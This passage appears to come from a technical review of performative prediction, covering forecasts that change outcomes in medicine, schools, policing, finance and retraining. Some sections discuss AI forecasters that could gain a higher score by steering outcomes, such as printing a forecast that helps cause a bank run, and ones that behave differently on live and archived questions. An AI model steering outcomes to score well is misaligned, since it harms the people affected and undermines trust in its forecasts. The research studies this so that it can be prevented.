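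Kirev and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in simulations using 5,000 artificial cases with the placebo effect, a dataset of credit records and a dataset of Californians' incomes. For the two real datasets, they used a separate model to estimate each person's outcome probability, then applied linear shifts of varying strength. The methods performed about equally when predictions had a weak influence on outcomes. As the influence grew, the learner that accounted for it did better than the other, and its accuracy approached 100 per cent in some settings.

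That accuracy is weak evidence that the classifier can tell people apart. When the placebo effect has strength 1, every prediction of decline comes true, so a classifier can be right every time by predicting decline for everyone. In the credit and income simulations, the strongest setting gave everyone the same label regardless of the prediction. The learner also received the exact shift in every case. The experiments confirm that the modified loss can be minimised in practice, but they don't test whether a modeller could determine the shift.

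### When the response is only roughly known

Suppose the modeller knows only an interval for each of the four constants, and the lengths of the intervals add up to *e*. Kirev and colleagues show that a learner using the midpoints will, with enough data, have an error rate at most about *e* above the best available. They also prove that for any learning algorithm, there are a population and a set of constants within the intervals for which its error rate is at least *e*/4 above the best, with probability at least one-half.

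Like Khanzadeh and colleagues' proof, this one compares two worlds with identical historical records. Suppose all patients look the same and half historically declined. An optimistic diagnosis has no effect, so it is wrong half the time. A pessimistic one changes the chance of decline to *a*₁*q* + 0.3, where *q* = 0.5 and doctors know only that *a*₁ lies between 0.3 and 0.5. At the lower value, patients look after themselves and 45 per cent decline, while at the higher value, worry harms them and 55 per cent decline.

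The optimistic diagnosis is more accurate in the first world and the pessimistic one in the second. Choosing the wrong one lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points, which is *e*/4 because *e* is 0.2. The learner sees the same half-and-half records in both worlds, so in at least one of them it chooses wrongly at least half the time. If the modeller knew only that *a*₁ must keep probabilities between 0 and 1, the interval for *a*₁ would have length 1 and the unavoidable loss of accuracy could reach 25 points.

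### Bounds that do not assume a form for the response

In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study the "performative excess risk" without requiring the modeller to specify a formula for people's reactions. This risk is the deployed model's average loss on the population it has influenced, minus the lowest average loss that any model in the same class would have on that population.

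They do need a limit on how abruptly the population can react. Their sensitivity condition measures the distance between two populations by how far the cases must move, on average, to turn one into the other. After deployment, this distance may be at most a constant ε times the sum of the distance between the populations before deployment and the difference between the models' parameters. A small change to a model can therefore cause only a small change in the population. The intensive care example violates this condition for a group of identical patients, because moving the forecast across 70 per cent changes the death rate from 90 to 20 per cent.

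The bounds also depend on how many people react to the predictions. A routing company might test its model on drivers in San Francisco and use the share who change their behaviour to estimate the share in the whole Bay Area. Records of uninfluenced outcomes don't contain this information either. One part of the bound shrinks as the sample grows, but another grows with the share of people who react, so the bound never falls to zero if that share stays constant. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it.

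In the worst case, the sample reacts in the opposite way to the population. Drivers in the trial make the forecasts come true, so the model looks accurate, but drivers elsewhere then make them fail. Suppose the model forecasts a 90 per cent chance of a jam. If 90 per cent of such forecasts come true in the trial but only 10 per cent do after the full launch, a model with no apparent error is wrong by 80 percentage points. This can happen even if the same share of drivers reacts in the trial and elsewhere, because the two groups can react in opposite directions.

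Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their theory with German employment records. Job centres often predict who will stay unemployed and offer training to those at high risk, which may make the prediction false. The researchers followed 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012 and found that 1,816 of them, about 3 per cent, had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. They fitted a simple model, refitted it to the changed data, and calculated that its loss on the original population would exceed its loss on the changed sample by at most about 0.3 nats, with 95 per cent confidence. (A nat is the unit of the logarithmic score.)

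This figure applies only to the original population, before anyone in it reacts to the new model. The researchers had no records of past predictions, so they could not establish that forecasts caused the 1,816 changes, and they call the exercise a "mere illustration". The bound is also large, since a forecaster that always predicts 50 per cent has a loss of only 0.69 nats, and a gap of 0.3 could cancel much of a model's advantage over guessing.

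The arithmetic in the appendix also does not match the theorem. It takes a square root where the theorem, with the stated dimension of four, requires a fourth root, and it multiplies the term for people's reactions by 5/3 where the listed constants give at least 5. Correcting both errors gives a bound of a little over 1 nat, which is too loose to guarantee that the model beats a forecaster that always predicts 50 per cent.

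To study a reacting population, the researchers simulated 41,585 people. They assumed that job centres trained between 1 and 50 per cent of them and that everyone trained found work. The bound became weaker as the share trained grew. Even at 1 per cent, with the constants in the appendix, the term for people's reactions is about 5.6 nats, which is more than the model's largest possible loss on any one person, about 5.3 nats. The bound is therefore too loose to usefully limit the model's error, though the trade-off behind it may still be real.

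### Why a bound on the error does not identify the policy

Even a tight bound would not determine which forecasting policy a model had learned. Performative excess risk compares a forecast with other forecasts on the outcomes that the first forecast produced, so it ignores whether a different forecast would have led to better outcomes. Among the placebo patients with a 45 per cent baseline, both diagnoses have an excess risk of zero, because most patients decline after doctors predict decline and most recover after doctors predict recovery.

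The bank-run example shows the same thing for probabilities. The last column gives the excess loss under the quadratic rule, which is 2(*p* − *f*(*p*))².

| Policy | Printed forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-influence forecast | 20% | 15.8% | 0.0035 |
| Lowest fixed point | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Highest fixed point | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Quadratic-score maximiser | 100% | 94.6% | 0.0058 |

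A guarantee that the excess loss will stay below 0.01 would hold for all four policies, even though the chance of a run under them ranges from 10 to 94.6 per cent. Kirev and colleagues' performative risk distinguishes these outcomes because it compares classifiers by their error in the world each would create. But minimising it selects the policy that predicts decline at 0.41 and above.

Both theories also treat a trained model as a fixed function from a case's features to a forecast. That is a fair description of a credit-scoring formula, but not of a language model that can distinguish live questions from archived ones. If the archive contains no signs that a question is live, a modeller can't use the model's error on archived questions to predict how it will respond to such signs, even if the modeller knows exactly how depositors will react to every forecast.

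## What has happened when models trained on past records were put to use?

Medicine has the best-analysed examples of models that learned from past records and then changed later outcomes. A typical model might estimate a patient's chance of surviving six months. Many hospitals write a threshold into their rules of care and give a treatment only to patients on one side of it. They usually adopt the model because it predicted well on existing records. But those records show how patients fared under the old treatment rules, and adopting the model changes those rules.

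### A harmful model that still ranks patients well

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. It decides to treat only those likely to live longest. Researchers train a model to predict survival, using records from years when the hospital treated everyone. The model correctly learns that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

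The example has no figures, so suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy does not change survival in the first group and doubles it in the second.

| Tumour | Forecast of survival | Survivors when the hospital treats everyone | Survivors when it follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

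Following the model leads to 20 more deaths, yet a hospital that checked the model in the usual way would think it had improved. The most common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. For two groups, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who came from the group with the higher forecast and the share of deaths that came from the other group. Under the old rule, both shares are 60 per cent, so the AUC is 0.60. Under the new rule, the shares are 60 of 80 survivors and 80 of 120 deaths, so the AUC is 0.71. It rises because the extra deaths are all among patients whom the model already ranked lower.

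van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if some group of patients does worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This is a looser sense of the word than a forecast that comes true, since the forecast of 40 per cent is now 20 points too high. Only the ranking has held up.

They prove that a model is always self-fulfilling in this sense if doctors reserve a treatment for patients with good forecasts and the treatment harms nobody. Either the patients with poor forecasts lose a useful treatment or the others gain one, and either change widens the gap between the groups. This holds however well the model predicted the old records. The proof assumes two groups of patients and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one. In simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more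 than 0.1, even though the treatment effects were not extreme.

None of this measures what happened in a real hospital, but doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, to avoid treating patients who are likely to do badly anyway. This makes sense only if patients with a poor outlook benefit little from treatment, which is true of some but not others. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ECMO, a machine that takes over the work of the lungs or heart. It may be futile for someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, but it may save a transplant recipient whose risk of death is also high.

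Acting on a forecast sometimes changes how a patient dies but not whether they die. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls such forecasts "operative" and those that change the outcome "transformative". If doctors withdraw life support from a patient who would have died anyway, this does no harm by van Amsterdam and colleagues' definition. But the death looks the same as one caused by the withdrawal, so the doctors can't tell from it whether the forecast was right.

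### What a check on calibration can detect

A model is calibrated if 40 per cent of the patients it gives a 40 per cent chance of an outcome go on to have that outcome. Unlike the AUC, this check detects the change in the radiotherapy example, because only 20 per cent of the patients with a 40 per cent forecast now survive.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues studied models that are calibrated on old records and lead doctors to treat some groups and not others. They proved that such a model stays calibrated after deployment only if, for every group, either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to the outcome rate. Calibration on the old records means that each group's forecast equals its old outcome rate, so if the same forecast is still calibrated after deployment, the new rate must equal the old one. A hospital that requires good calibration both before and after deployment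 is therefore requiring a model that does not change any group's outcome rate.

The forecast is the baseline *b*, and it can be right after deployment only if the response function gives *f*(*b*) = *b*. The result does not cover models that are calibrated only after deployment, and these may have had a large effect on outcomes. The bank forecast of 90 per cent is one example. Perdomo points out that someone who saw only post-deployment data might conclude that such a forecaster was very good and had no influence.

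Poor calibration shows that something has changed and, if the model reports the baseline, in which direction. The model forecast 40 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and the rate is now 20 per cent, so survival has fallen by 20 points. But this compares outcomes before and after deployment, so a new drug or another change in care could also explain the difference. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, the better test is a trial that randomly gives only some carers access to the model, then compares how the two groups' patients fare.

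Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guidance from the American and European medicines regulators and found that the recommended monitoring centred on predictive performance. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a standard checklist for publishing medical prediction models, does not require developers to report how treatments prompted by the model might affect its performance.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

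A useful model can also look like a bad one. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients and its model raises an alert for 100 of them. Without extra care, 50 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 50 of the other 900. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 30 of the 50 deteriorations in the alerted group. The share of alerts followed by deterioration then falls from 50 to 20 per cent, the share of deteriorating patients who had an alert falls from 50 to 29 per cent, and the AUC falls from 0.72 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by these figures might switch it off, even though they fell because doctors had acted on its alerts.

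Whether a change in AUC is good or bad news depends on what the model predicts and on what doctors did before. Under the assumptions of van Amsterdam and colleagues, there are four possibilities:

| Who gets the treatment under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
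| Patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model is in the first row and the alerts are in the last. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for checking afterwards whether a model that a hospital never properly tested did harm, but they do not recommend it for evaluating new models.

The size of the distortion in practice is harder to estimate because the figures come from simulations. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) took patient records for a published model and altered them as if doctors had followed its alerts. They marked some untreated patients as treated, then deleted some of the bad outcomes. The model's measured accuracy dropped as treatment became more frequent and more effective, although the model had not changed. In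 further simulations that raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of alerts that appeared correct was about 65 per cent below its true value, and the share of cases that the model appeared to catch was about 40 per cent too low.

Their remedy is to add the prevented cases back. In the example above, the doctors prevented 30 cases among 100 alerts, so adding 30 points to the observed 20 per cent recovers the true 50. In practice the hospital has to estimate the number of prevented cases from how many more patients doctors treated once they had the model and how much the treatment helped. The estimate of how much the treatment helped is reliable only if the analyst has accounted for every reason why doctors treat some patients and not others, and Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this.

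An earlier simulation suggests that models can also interfere with one another. *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023) used 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston and imagined that doctors acted on one model that predicted death and another that predicted kidney injury. When both ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1 to 28 per cent. If the hospital built the mortality model after the kidney model was already in use, the mortality model's specificity was 8 to 15 per cent lower. (Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model correctly leaves unflagged.)

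A model's accuracy can drop even when nobody acts on its warnings, so a drop does not prove that the warnings worked. *From prediction to practice* reports on a model that predicted which patients would miss their MRI appointments. The hospital first ran the model for 13 months, on 5,882 appointments, without anyone acting on its forecasts. Its AUC was 0.61, down from 0.65 on the validation data, partly because the mix of appointments had changed. If staff had been using the forecasts, the same drop could have looked like a sign that they had helped prevent missed appointments. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise the same question about a widely used sepsis model that did poorly when outside researchers tested it. The model may have been bad at predicting sepsis, or doctors may have acted on its alerts in time.

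### A school warning system with a measured effect

Unlike the hospital simulations, the evidence from schools includes an estimate of how a forecast affected real people. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to estimate the chance of finishing high school on time. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with data on over 200,000 pupils.

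The system ranked pupils well. About 97 per cent of those it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 70 per cent of those it labelled high-risk and about 90 per cent of pupils statewide. These figures alone do not show whether the system helped the high-risk pupils, harmed them or had no effect.

To find out which, Perdomo and colleagues used the rounded-forecast method described earlier. The state turned a continuous score into risk categories, so they compared graduation rates just above and just below a cut-off. They estimated that a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −2 to 12. If the effect is real, the label makes the predicted outcome slightly less likely, as intended. But the interval includes zero, as does the interval for only those schools that actively used the system. The estimate applies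 only to pupils near a cut-off.

Randomised trials have found little benefit from early-warning systems in schools. In 2014 the US Department of Education assigned about half of a group of 73 schools, with roughly 38,000 pupils in total, to adopt such a system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence than the rest, but no fewer suspensions and no fewer pupils with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

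One explanation is that schools may not have acted on the warnings. Wisconsin recommended that schools help high-risk pupils first, but did not require it. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically collected data on what schools did in response to the scores, so researchers can't tell which schools did nothing and which tried something that didn't work.

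Perdomo and colleagues suspect a deeper reason is that schools already had enough information about who might drop out. Five schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts. The researchers argue that choosing pupils by the characteristics of their school and district would have raised graduation rates at least as much as the individual scores did. If so, a more accurate forecast of each pupil's baseline would have changed very little.

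Labels may also harm students. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), former pupils said that the system made students of colour feel set apart, and one said of its high-risk list, "you're already labeling them". Nobody in these accounts measured whether the label discouraged anyone. Near the cut-offs, the 5 per cent estimate would already include any such discouragement, because it is the net effect of everything the label led to.

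### Police officers and financial markets

Police departments in the United States use early-intervention systems to find officers likely to be involved in misconduct or injuries to the public. Researchers at the University of Chicago built one that learned from past records. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2019), it identified 10 to 20 per cent more of the officers who had such an incident within a year than the existing system did, with 50 to 60 per cent fewer false alarms.

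Those figures describe accuracy. Early intervention could plausibly lead to fewer incidents, but the figures don't show that it did. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) uses this system to argue that analysts should not always treat influence as a nuisance to correct for, since the scores are meant to change how officers and supervisors behave. Those changes also make the original measure of accuracy hard to reuse. If a supervisor retrains a flagged officer and no incident follows, the records show a false alarm, even if the retraining prevented an incident.

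In finance, people act on forecasts by trading. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, uses a simple model to show how the most accurate forecaster on past data can become the worst. In the model, a signal of size *H* predicts an average return of *H* when nobody trades on it. A bold forecaster reports *H*, and a cautious one reports a quarter of *H*. Their mean squared errors on past data are 0.25 and 0.81, respectively, so the bold one would rank first on a benchmark that used past data.

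If many funds now trade on the forecast, and their trading lowers the return by 1.35 times the forecast, the bold forecaster does worse. When the signal is 1 per cent, it predicts a gain of 1 per cent, but the average result is a loss of 0.35 per cent. Its mean squared error rises to 2.07, while the cautious forecaster's falls to 0.42. The fixed point is 0.43*H*. The cautious forecaster is closer to it only by luck, because neither forecaster allows for the effect of trading.

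The numbers are invented, but markets do show the pattern. Schmitt cites McLean and Pontiff, who found that published signals lose predictive power once investors know about them. Some of that loss could have come from signals that were statistical flukes and would have faded anyway. A more dramatic case came in August 2007, when many funds using similar computer-driven strategies lost money at the same time.

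### Language models that forecast world events

The risk scores in Wisconsin's schools and in hospitals are simple formulas that behave as no-influence forecasters, like the credit-scoring model discussed earlier. Any harm they do comes from people acting on a score that describes the world before they acted. These cases are good evidence that a forecaster can do damage without seeking influence, but they can't show what a more capable forecaster would do, because such simple formulas can't predict how people will react.

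Language models might be able to predict public events. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave twelve models 464 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The questions concerned events after the models' training data ended, and Lu supplied summaries of news articles from before each outcome. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a Brier score of 0.135. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts, so lower is better, and always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. A group of experts who answered some of the same questions did significantly better than the models.

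Lu projected that language models would match the experts before May 2027 if they kept improving at the same rate. OpenAI and its competitors have released far more capable models since, so the scores are weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

The forecasts in this test could hardly have influenced anything, because the questions date from July to December 2024 and OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. The test is therefore a fair measure of accuracy, but it can't show which policy the model followed, since every policy from the no-influence forecast to the score-maximising one would have given the same answers. The baseline also includes any effect of the forecasts that people on Metaculus had already published.

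Forecasts can affect the outcomes of some questions more than others. A forecast of American inflation is unlikely to change inflation much. But Lu's set also included questions about whether certain companies would file for bankruptcy by a given date, and a trusted forecast that a company will fail could frighten its lenders.

Lu also found that o3 forecast less accurately when the request was for a story instead of a direct answer to the question. With the same news, its score worsened from 0.135 to 0.199 when it was asked to write a scene, set on the day the answer became known, in which two famous forecasters discuss the question. This shows that accuracy under one kind of request may not carry over to another, though it isn't evidence about how models behave when their predictions affect outcomes.

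Besides answering old questions, language models forecast events that are still undecided, as in the bot tournaments that Metaculus runs. Lu suggests that good models could make forecasting sites and prediction markets more informative. People could read or trade on such forecasts before the outcome is known, but Lu's study does not measure what happens when they do.

Measuring how publishing forecasts affects outcomes would require publishing them for a random half of the open questions and withholding the rest. Even 464 questions would be too few to reliably detect a modest effect. By Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula, if the events were about as likely as not and publication raised their probability by 9 percentage points, a test with 232 questions in each half would detect the increase only about half the time. The test could also miss larger effects if self-fulfilling and self-defeating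 forecasts cancelled each other out.

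## Does retraining on influenced outcomes correct the forecaster?

When a deployed model becomes less accurate, its developers usually retrain it on recent data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this as the standard remedy for every kind of shift in the data. If the model itself caused the shift, the recent data contain its effects, which historical records lack. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, in the 2020 paper that named performative prediction, call the procedure repeated risk minimisation. The developer deploys a model, collects the outcomes it has influenced, fits a new model to them, and repeats. This often makes the forecasts accurate, but the outcome they correctly predict can be a bad one, and sometimes the forecasts keep changing however many times the model is retrained.

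### Retraining the bank forecaster

Suppose the newspaper prints the same forecast for many similar banks, and the AI's developers then refit it to the share that had runs. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best new forecast is that share. If the first forecast is *p*, the next is therefore *f*(*p*), the one after that is *f*(*f*(*p*)), and each further refit applies *f* again. The table uses the bank-run function from earlier and assumes there are enough banks to measure each share exactly.

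| First forecast | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8% | 12.9% | 10.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 55% | 53.8% | 52.3% | 45.4% | 22.3% | 10.0% |
| 65% | 66.0% | 67.2% | 72.1% | 82.7% | 89.9% |

Near a fixed point, each round of retraining multiplies the forecast's distance from that point by roughly the slope of *f* there. The slopes given earlier are 0.4 at 10 per cent, 0.64 at 90 and 1.225 at 60, so this distance shrinks near 10 and 90 but grows near 60. Forecasts that start above 60 end at 90, and those that start below 60 end at 10.

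A model trained on historical data starts from the baseline, so the baseline determines where retraining leads. If the baseline were 65 per cent instead of 20, each forecast would be slightly too low, and each correction would make the next runs more likely. If the newspaper starts at exactly 60 per cent and observes only 100 banks, chance will typically put the observed share about five points above or below 60, and later rounds of retraining will tend to move the forecast further in that direction.

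### When retraining is sure to settle

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single model, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ/β

- ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. Changing the model's parameters by some distance shifts the resulting data by at most ε times that distance.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best values.
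- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if εβ/γ is below 1. For a single probability and the quadratic rule, β equals γ and ε is the steepest slope of *f*, so the condition is that the slope stays between −1 and 1 everywhere.

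The road from the earlier example meets the theorem's condition, with a slope of −0.5. Retraining moves the forecast from 80 per cent to 50, then 65, then 57.5, and each error is half the size of the last. The theorem guarantees a forecast within one point of the fixed point after six rounds, though five are enough here. The bank example fails the condition because its slope reaches about 1.245. Retraining still settles on a fixed point, but which one it reaches depends on the initial forecast.

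The other assumptions also matter. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues construct a case with a parameter between −1 and 1, an outcome equal to a small fraction of that parameter, and a loss proportional to the parameter times the outcome. After a slightly positive outcome, the best parameter is −1. This makes the next outcome negative, so the best parameter becomes 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however weak the influence, because this loss is a straight line with no upward curve.

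### Stable models and score-maximising models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. For a probability forecast under a strictly proper scoring rule, a stable forecast is a fixed point, which generally differs from the score-maximising forecast. They show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With numbers chosen for illustration, let the chance of heads be *f*(*p*) = 0.6 + 0.2*p* and the historical baseline be 70 per cent.

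| Forecast | Printed number | Resulting chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Score-maximising | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

Repeated retraining moves the forecast from 70 to 74, then to 74.8, and on towards 75. If the forecast were 83.3, the next retraining would lower it to 76.7.

It is easier to check that a model is stable than that it is score-maximising. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can check stability by retraining once on the data the model produces. To show that a model has the lowest possible loss, the developer would have to compare it with every other model, each on the data that model would produce.

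When influence is weak, the stable forecast is close to the score-maximising one. For a yes-or-no event and the quadratic rule, the bound of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues implies that the gap between them is no larger than the steepest slope of *f*. For the coin, the bound is 20 percentage points and the actual gap is 8.3. For the bank, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it rules nothing out. Retraining from the baseline in the bank example leads to a forecast of 10 per cent, while the forecast that maximises the quadratic score is 100 per cent.

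A stable model can also do lasting harm. In the earlier radiotherapy example, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours fell from 40 to 20 per cent once the hospital followed the model. A retrained model would forecast 20 per cent. The hospital would still withhold treatment and 20 per cent would still survive, so further retraining would change nothing. The forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, and the data would no longer show that treatment had doubled survival.

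### When retraining does not settle

Kirev and colleagues simulated retraining on the credit records described earlier. They kept the applicants' features fixed and, in each round, changed the labels to reflect the effect the previous classifier's predictions would have had. As before, a prediction of default changes an applicant's historical chance of default from *q* to *a*₁*q* + *a*₂, and a prediction of repayment changes it to *a*₃*q* + *a*₄.

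| *a*₁ | *a*₂ | *a*₃ | *a*₄ | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Settles on the classifier with the lowest error after deployment |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 | Oscillates between two classifiers |

Both results follow from the formulas. In the first row, a prediction of default makes default at least 80 per cent likely, while a prediction of repayment leaves the chance of default between 30 and 50 per cent. Predicting default is therefore wrong at most 20 per cent of the time and predicting repayment at least 30 per cent of the time, so predicting default for everyone gives the lowest error. Kirev and colleagues present this case as a success for retraining. It is a success in accuracy, but the applicants would have been better off with any other classifier.

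In the second row, anyone the classifier predicts will repay becomes more likely than not to default. An applicant with *q* = 0.5 has a 76 per cent chance of default after a prediction of repayment and a 40 per cent chance after a prediction of default. For every applicant with *q* below 0.625, the more likely outcome is the opposite of the last prediction, so the retrained classifier keeps reversing its predictions. The simulation used the exact response, so the oscillation did not come from a mistake about how applicants react.

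In the intensive care example, retraining on only the latest patients makes the forecast alternate between 90 and 20 per cent. These are the death rates without and with the extra care that doctors give when the forecast is above 70. If the developers instead fit each model to all the records so far, the forecast is the overall death rate, which falls when doctors give extra care and rises when they don't. The forecast eventually stays close to 70, and about five in seven patients then go without extra care.

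*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one can reach a stable model in a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone. It also reports faster convergence in experiments.

A more general result holds if developers accept a random mixture of models. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model on the same data, and a no-regret algorithm's average regret falls towards zero. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that choosing at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced gives a stable mixture, meaning that no single model would have had a noticeably lower expected loss on the data the mixture generates. The proof requires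 no assumption about how people respond, so it covers thresholds like the one in intensive care.

The guarantee is only that forecasts match outcomes on average, as in the vaccination example. In intensive care, forecasts just below 70 per cent are about 20 points too low, and forecasts just above it are about 50 points too high.

Requiring a single stable model can make the problem intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once influence slightly exceeds the limit of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, finding a stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, a problem for which researchers think no efficient method exists. The result concerns models with many parameters. For a single probability with a continuous response, a developer could find a fixed point by repeatedly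 halving the range in which it must lie.

A mixture avoids this difficulty, but finding one by online learning may take many deployments, and each deployment exposes another group of patients or depositors to a provisional forecast. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) reduces the number of deployments by treating the search for a stable mixture as a minimax problem, the kind that arises in games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

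### When the forecast dominates the outcome

Some forecasts influence outcomes far more than the convergence condition allows. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) considers a video site that gives a video more prominence when it predicts a longer watch time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video's quality alone earns it 2 minutes of watch time and that each predicted minute adds 3 more. Starting from a forecast of 0, ordinary retraining produces forecasts of 2, 8 and then 26 minutes, and they keep growing. The only fixed point is minus 1 minute, which is impossible because watch time can't be negative.

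Hardt adds regularisation, a penalty on large forecasts. If the penalty divides each refitted forecast by 7, the forecast settles at 0.5 minutes, and that of a video half as good settles at 0.25. The ranking now follows quality, even though the site's influence is stronger. But people watch the first video for 3.5 minutes, seven times the forecast. Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking but not the absolute numbers. The ranking can also change if the site's influence differs between videos. A correct ranking is useful for choosing videos, but not for a depositor who needs a probability. Oesterheld and colleagues add that regularisation makes a proper scoring rule improper, so the rule would reward misreporting even when the forecast has no influence.

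A forecaster can also use retraining to learn how outcomes respond to its forecasts. If every predicted minute added only half a minute, the forecasts would go from 0 to 2 to 3. The second change is half the first, so the coefficient is 0.5, and the site could go straight to the fixed point of 4. Hardt proves that two rounds are enough whenever the response is linear and does not change between rounds. The bank's response is curved, so the same calculation from 20, 15.8 and 12.9 per cent gives a fixed point of 6.9 per cent, when the true one is 10.

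Hardt applies the theory to language models trained partly on text from their earlier versions. If a tenth of each new training set is real text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and real text shrinks by a tenth each round, so it falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If the developers keep all the old generated text and add new text in the same proportions, the same reduction takes roughly ten billion rounds. Both results assume that the real text doesn't react to the model, which would not hold for news reports about a bank run that a forecast helped to cause.

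### Two gradients

Retraining leads towards fixed points because it treats the recorded outcomes as given. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes this using a stop-gradient, a machine learning operation that holds a quantity constant while the program calculates how to adjust the model. Here that quantity is the event's probability, *f*(*p*).

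The table shows the two gradients from the earlier discussion of training, computed for the bank's expected quadratic score. A positive number means training raises the forecast.

| Current forecast | With a stop-gradient: 4[*f*(*p*) − *p*] | With credit for influence: 4[*f*(*p*) − *p*] + *f*′(*p*)(4*p* − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.64 |
| 20% | −0.17 | −1.06 |
| 55% | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| 60% | 0 | +0.49 |
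| 90% | 0 | +1.02 |

At 55 per cent the gradients point in opposite directions. Small steps along the first lower the forecast to 10 per cent, while small steps along the second raise it to 100 per cent, where the expected score is highest. If the forecast starts at 20 per cent, however, small steps along the second lower it to about 3 per cent, where the actual chance of a run is about 8 per cent. The expected score there is 0.844, higher than at any nearby forecast but lower than the 0.892 at 100 per cent. Giving credit for influence therefore leads training towards a higher expected score, but small steps may not reach the highest one.

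Ordinary gradient descent gives a forecaster no credit for influencing outcomes, but a small change of method can restore that credit. For example, a developer could publish randomly chosen forecasts, record each one's average score, and then always publish the one with the highest average. Treutlein and colleagues point out that this finds the score-maximising forecast. Similarly, an algorithm that minimises regret is driven towards accuracy if the alternative forecasts are scored on the outcomes that actually occurred, but towards score maximisation if they are scored on the outcomes they would have caused.

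Treutlein and colleagues prefer forecasters with a stop-gradient to score maximisers, but think it would be safer still for a forecaster to predict only things it cannot influence.

### How selection exposes a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues showed in 2020 that a process outside the training algorithm can restore credit for influence. They call a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data "auto-induced distributional shift". The incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the shift would improve the algorithm's performance but the algorithm doesn't learn to cause it. In the two small tests described earlier, ordinary learners didn't learn to cause the shift, but learners did when an outer loop repeatedly copied the best performers.

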